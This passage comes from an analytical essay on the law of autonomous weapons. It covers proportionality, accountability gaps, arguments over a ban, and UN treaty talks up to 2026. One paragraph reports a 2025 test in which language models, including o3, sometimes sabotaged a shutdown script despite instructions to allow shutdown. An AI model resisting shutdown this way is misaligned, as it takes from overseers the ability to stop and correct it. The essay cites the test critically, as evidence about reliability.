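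Schmitt and Thurnher do not say how long a weapon may operate without updated settings, and their limit conflicts with one of their reasons for wanting autonomy. An army needs autonomous weapons most where jamming cuts the radio link, but there it cannot update the settings after launch. Schmitt and Thurnher say commanders should recognize that in such places launch will probably be the last opportunity for human judgment. Under their rule, missions there should be short unless very little is likely to change.

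### Whether anyone can judge in advance

Human Rights Watch tested the idea of programmed proportionality with a hypothetical aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus might drive up, and the leader's importance depends on who it is and on the moment in the war. A preset ceiling on civilian harm deals with the bus if the sensors detect it, because the estimated harm rises and the aircraft holds fire. The ceiling also works if a commander named the leader and set a limit for that target an hour earlier. But if nobody had considered that leader, no human has judged the target's military value, and Schmitt and Thurnher's scheme gives the aircraft no basis for attacking.

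A change in the leader's importance is harder to handle. A deputy might take over command while the aircraft circles, and its sensors would probably not detect this. The Protocol requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, and Schmitt and Thurnher say this duty applies fully to autonomous weapons. But if nobody is monitoring the mission, or nobody can reach the aircraft, the change may not become apparent to anyone able to cancel the attack.

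The lawyer Sebastian Wuschka argued that using autonomous weapons would always be unlawful, because machines cannot be trusted to assess proportionality. Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale, replied in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) that the law requires the weapon's use to be lawful given what the commander knows at launch, not a programmed response to every possible situation. Someone who launches the Harpy knows that it will attack only certain types of radar, within a limited area and time, which is enough to judge proportionality beforehand. Crootof would generally not allow long-range unsupervised missions or missions in unknown territory. Her argument supports Schmitt and Thurnher for weapons like the Harpy, but not for an aircraft that searches a city for leaders.

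Between 2023 and 2025, the journal that published "Out of the Loop" ran a debate on human judgment in war. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no negative emotions. Real soldiers are prone to bias and fear, and Heller thought machines would eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Schmitt and Thurnher had claimed less, since they left the subjective judgments to humans.

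In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. The question matters even more for Schmitt and Thurnher than for Heller, because their answer on proportionality depends on moving the decision earlier. But Schwarz and Renic also describe people using Project Maven, an American AI targeting program, who may approve as many as eighty targets an hour, which leaves forty-five seconds for each. An officer who spent a morning setting a ceiling might well have thought harder about military advantage than they do, so a human's presence at the moment of attack does not guarantee better judgment.

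In 2025 Heller replied in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law mostly relies on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, which machines may learn to recognize better than soldiers do. A state would have to show that its machine complied at least as well as soldiers in the kind of fighting at issue. Heller thought this might happen soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat. However, these visible facts matter mainly for distinction, and a camera cannot detect what destroying a tank is worth on a particular day. Marta Bo, another critic in the exchange, had objected that proportionality takes more than recognizing and classifying objects, and Heller's reply does little to answer her.

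Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the possibility that by strictly complying with the law, these weapons could conflict with its humanitarian ethos. This might happen because a soldier who may lawfully fire sometimes chooses not to, while a machine may fire whenever the estimate is within the ceiling. Heller doubts that soldiers' restraint makes war more humane overall, partly because their compassion comes with bias and negative emotions.

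### Whether machines stay within their limits

Ceilings and thresholds protect civilians only if the machine stays within them. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a system may malfunction, as a missile does when it loses guidance, and that an enemy might hack it, but they state flatly that robots will not "go rogue". They dismiss the idea of machines taking on a life of their own as a Hollywood invention, citing an interview with one researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory. This confidence is harder to justify because, two pages earlier, they predicted systems that would learn from their surroundings and adapt.

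Schwarz and Renic object that developers will have to train these weapons, not just program them, so a slight mismatch between the training data and what the sensors pick up may substantially change how the weapons behave. Engineers could put the limit in ordinary code that blocks any attack with an estimate above one expected casualty. But the estimate would depend on trained software that recognizes people. If that software overlooks a family in a doorway, the estimate might be 0.6 when the true figure is three, and the weapon would kill them without exceeding its limit. Much of Schwarz and Renic's evidence about unreliable AI comes from medicine and general research on computer vision, not from weapons.

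Some trained systems have also disobeyed direct instructions. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave language models simple math problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the script, and OpenAI's o3 occasionally did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These were general-purpose models in an artificial test, and a weapon's software may be much narrower. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a weapon will obey the limits set for it. Commanders would need evidence from tests in conditions close to the mission's, and retraining could make that evidence out of date. Substantial retraining would also require a new legal review under Schmitt and Thurnher's own rule on significant modifications.

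## Accountability, the case against a ban and the article's reception

Even if a commander tests an autonomous weapon carefully, sets a low limit on civilian harm and keeps the mission short, the weapon may kill a family. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch asked whom a court could punish for such a killing and found no satisfactory answer.

Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the machine itself could be held responsible. Commanders do not ordinarily answer for crimes that their soldiers choose to commit, and the organization thought it no fairer to blame them for a machine they could not fully control. A programmer cannot foresee everything an autonomous machine will do. A manufacturer would face a civil suit at most, and few victims of a distant war could bring one. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would achieve nothing.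 Human Rights Watch conceded that command responsibility would probably apply to a commander who recklessly deployed the weapon knowing that it might attack civilians unlawfully.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this conclusion rests on a false premise. Even if nobody controls a particular engagement, people decided how to program the machine and decided to launch it. Anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is an operator who uses it to commit one. Command responsibility extends to their superiors, including any who learn of the crime only afterwards and do nothing to hold anyone responsible.

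Schmitt and Thurnher call the idea that engineers might answer for war crimes committed with their machines "spurious", unless the engineers designed the machines for that purpose. This is hard to reconcile with their account of human judgment, in which people make some of the law's value judgments while developing the weapon. An engineer who carelessly sets the ceiling on civilian harm too high has made one of those judgments badly, but has committed no crime under their scheme. They expect the commander to understand the values in the software before launch, so their scheme depends heavily on whether commanders can do so.

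### Three ways for a machine to kill civilians

Both sides agree that an officer who programs a machine to shoot everyone in a village is guilty of murder, as is any superior who knew and let it happen.

Schmitt and Thurnher also call it a war crime for an operator to send a machine that cannot tell fighters from shoppers into a crowded market. They think this is much more likely than someone deliberately programming a machine to commit war crimes. Human Rights Watch's concession about reckless commanders covers many of the same cases. Any remaining disagreement is about what the operator knew about the machine.

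Under the rules that Schmitt and Thurnher describe, an autonomous weapon can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. Suppose an army tests such a weapon for months in realistic conditions, the army's lawyers approve it, and a commander sends it on a short mission over a thinly populated valley. Dust, evening light and some men carrying tent poles lead the software to classify a wedding party as an armed patrol, and the weapon kills twelve people. Nobody intended this, and no reasonable officer would have foreseen it.

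The main dispute is about the wedding party, and Schmitt and Thurnher's discussion of accountability does not cover this kind of failure. They conclude that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of autonomous weapons. In this case, that is true only in the weak sense that the commander has to explain the decision to launch, and has a good explanation for it.

Schmitt and Thurnher could fairly answer that the law already accepts some harm for which no one is criminally liable. A pilot who fires a missile with proper care is not a criminal if it loses guidance and hits a house, and neither is a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake. It would be unjust to convict a commander merely because somebody ought to be convicted. Human Rights Watch does not ask for that; it wants to keep the weapon off the battlefield so that no one has to decide whom to hold responsible.

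How much the gap matters therefore depends on how often machines fail in ways that nobody could have foreseen, and how long those failures remain unforeseeable. After the deaths in the valley, the army knows that dust and tent poles can cause the machine to fail. A commander who launches the same machine in the same conditions a month later can no longer claim that the failure was unforeseeable. Schmitt and Thurnher mention in a footnote that the law obliges armed forces to investigate possible war crimes, and these investigations would help later commanders foresee such failures. But engineers may retrain the software in the meantime, and the retrained version may fail differently.

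### Knowing use and recklessness

"Out of the Loop" is inconsistent about the state of mind that makes an act a war crime. Its section on accountability limits liability to people who "knowingly use the system" and their responsible superiors, but the conclusion, two pages later, extends accountability to "any recklessness or criminal misuse".

The difference matters in the market example. An operator who launches the machine knowing that it cannot tell fighters from shoppers is guilty under either standard. One who has read a test report warning of trouble in crowds, suspects that the machine will kill civilians, and launches it anyway is reckless, and escapes liability if the law requires knowledge. One who never opened the report is merely negligent and would escape liability under both standards. The "should have known" test in command responsibility does not change this, because it applies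 to a superior's failure to deal with other people's crimes and not to an operator's own attack.

International courts have applied different standards. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians. With autonomous weapons, suspicion will probably be more common than knowledge, because test results give an operator error rates rather than a forecast of what the machine will do on a given occasion. If a court requires knowledge, the accountability gap would cover not only cases like the wedding party but also many like the market. Schmitt and Thurnher's answer is much stronger if their conclusion states the law correctly and the earlier sentence was loosely worded.

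### "Mind the Gap" and the commander's defense

In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published a longer treatment of the subject, *Mind the Gap*. Its summary allows for direct criminal responsibility only in "rare circumstances", where a commander or operator had the specific intention and the capability to commit crimes by misusing the weapon. This exception is narrower than Human Rights Watch's earlier one for recklessness.

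It also gives several reasons why command responsibility would fail. The doctrine applies when a subordinate commits a crime, which a machine cannot do because it has no mental state. A commander might lack the technical knowledge to anticipate a particular unlawful act, or might anticipate it but be unable to prevent it because communications had broken down or the machine acted too fast. Punishing the machine afterwards would make no sense.

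The point about mental states is correct but does not apply to Schmitt and Thurnher's version of the doctrine. Human Rights Watch treats the machine as the subordinate, on the view that such weapons are in some ways legally analogous to soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher treat the person who programmed or launched the machine as the subordinate, and that person can commit a crime. The inability to intervene after launch is not a strong objection either, since a gunner who cannot recall a shell is still responsible for firing it.

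It is harder to determine what a commander could have anticipated. The best argument for holding commanders responsible comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Schmitt and Thurnher reproduce at length. It tells people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care". Before the Pentagon fields a system that needs special approval, reviewers must confirm that the army has tested it under realistic conditions, that trained operators can readily understand its interface, and that training covers its capabilities and limitations. A commander who has had that training cannot easily plead ignorance, and one who launches the weapon without it has been careless. The directive therefore makes more failures foreseeable and makes commanders answerable for more of them. However, it does nothing about failures that the tests did not reveal, and it is only one country's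 policy.

Human Rights Watch examined civil courts as well, using the United States as its example because American law is generally friendly to people who sue. The obstacles are formidable even there:

- Victims cannot sue the armed forces over policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapons, or over combat in wartime or acts in a foreign country.
- A contractor is immune if it built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. It is also immune from claims about wartime acts.
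- Without these immunities, a victim would still have to prove a defect in very complex software. Dead civilians do not prove one, because the attack may have been lawful.

Most of this would also apply to a family whose house was bombed by a piloted aircraft. The immunities leave victims of war with poor access to American courts, which is a serious complaint whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Only the difficulty of proving a defect is clearly worse with autonomous weapons.

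A state could instead compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch rejects this as a substitute because it would condemn nobody and do little to deter the next killing. Human Rights Watch is right that compensation is not punishment, but in the valley, where nobody did anything wrong, it may be the only just remedy. Neither "Out of the Loop" nor existing law guarantees it. Additional Protocol I requires a state to pay compensation for violations, and an unforeseeable accident may not be one.

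### Unnecessary, premature and unlikely

Schmitt and Thurnher call an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". The phrase combines legal, policy and operational claims, which need different evidence.

The legal part of the case against a ban is the weakest. States make treaties to change the law, so they can ban a weapon that is now lawful, and a ban could be wise even if Schmitt and Thurnher are right at every step about existing law. In 1995 states prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. Members of the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions gave up weapons that the United States, which joined neither treaty, still regards as lawful.

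Schmitt and Thurnher's claim that a ban is unnecessary is better. They argue that the law already forbids the worst weapons and uses, and that its rules on attacks are strong enough to protect civilians from the rest. This is persuasive about armies that obey the law. Human Rights Watch doubts that armies, once they had the weapons, would use them only in the limited settings where they are lawful. It also expects the weapons to spread to states and armed groups with little regard for the rules. A ban would not bind armed groups or states that refused to join, but it could make the weapons scarcer. Compliance with a ban on possession is also easier to check than a commander's reasoning about a particular road.

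Schmitt and Thurnher also thought a ban was premature, because nobody yet understood the weapons and giving them up early might sacrifice both a military advantage and a means of sparing civilians. They cited the International Committee of the Red Cross, which they said had "sagely" suggested in 2011 taking time to analyze the issues. In August 2026 the Committee published a working paper listing the "critical elements" that a binding treaty to regulate the weapons should contain (ICRC 2026).

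Schmitt and Thurnher answer the complaint that machines let one side kill without risk by saying that the law of war has never required a fair fight. They are right about the law, but the rules on how to fight do not address Human Rights Watch's worry about wars becoming easier to start.

Schmitt and Thurnher recognized the blinding-laser ban as a difficulty and addressed it in a footnote. They called it the only contemporary case of states banning a weapon before fielding it, and explained that armies gave up very little, since lasers that dazzle people temporarily can generally do the same job. Autonomous weapons have no such substitute where jamming cuts the link to remotely controlled weapons. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports the view that a ban is easier to get and to keep when armies can do without the weapon. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave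 notice that they were leaving that treaty because they wanted mines against a possible Russian attack.

### The prediction and the treaty talks

Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that calls for a ban were "unlikely to gain much traction with states". They thought an international consensus on prohibition was highly implausible, and doubted that any state would seriously consider a ban until it better understood the weapons' dangers and military uses.

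States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty they had earlier expanded to ban blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair produced successive drafts from 2024. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 held that position. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

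The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities for more work on autonomous weapons, though its resolutions on the subject are not binding. The vote in December 2024 was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those abstaining. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. It followed a committee vote on a text that, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, called for the Geneva talks to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", which falls short of a ban.

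The Convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin by the end of the year. On 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, around 100 countries had backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether any rules will be binding.

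The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that, according to the conference's Swiss chair, the 128 member states would start drafting an instrument. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Schmitt and Thurnher could agree with that headline as worded, since they would hold the commander accountable instead.

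Schmitt and Thurnher's prediction was wrong about traction. Around 100 governments support binding rules, so the idea has gained some, even if many of them want regulation rather than the absolute prohibition that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012. The prediction has been right so far about consensus, but that was easy to predict because any single member of the Convention can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

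Schmitt and Thurnher were less successful in explaining states' resistance. If states were only waiting to understand the weapons, recent wars should have made them readier to decide. Activists say that forces have used drones capable of striking targets independently in a few conflicts, though not widely. Yet the leading military powers are no keener on binding rules. The record better fits Steve Goose's 2012 warning that states would be harder to persuade once they had invested. Many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

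Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the Convention, where no single country could stop a treaty. Supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions took that route. Schmitt and Thurnher had cited both treaties as examples of what happens when a debate about weapons goes "off-course", partly because the United States stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably begin without the United States, Russia or Israel, and would not bind them.

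### Reception of the legal argument

The article's legal argument has fared better than its forecast. Wood still builds on the argument and Crootof reasons along similar lines, but others, such as Brenneke, reject its conclusion.

Governments have also adopted positions close to two of the article's premises. In 2019 the Convention's members endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. Neither text shows that diplomats took these ideas from Schmitt and Thurnher. Supporters of a treaty accept both ideas but conclude that states should add to the existing law.
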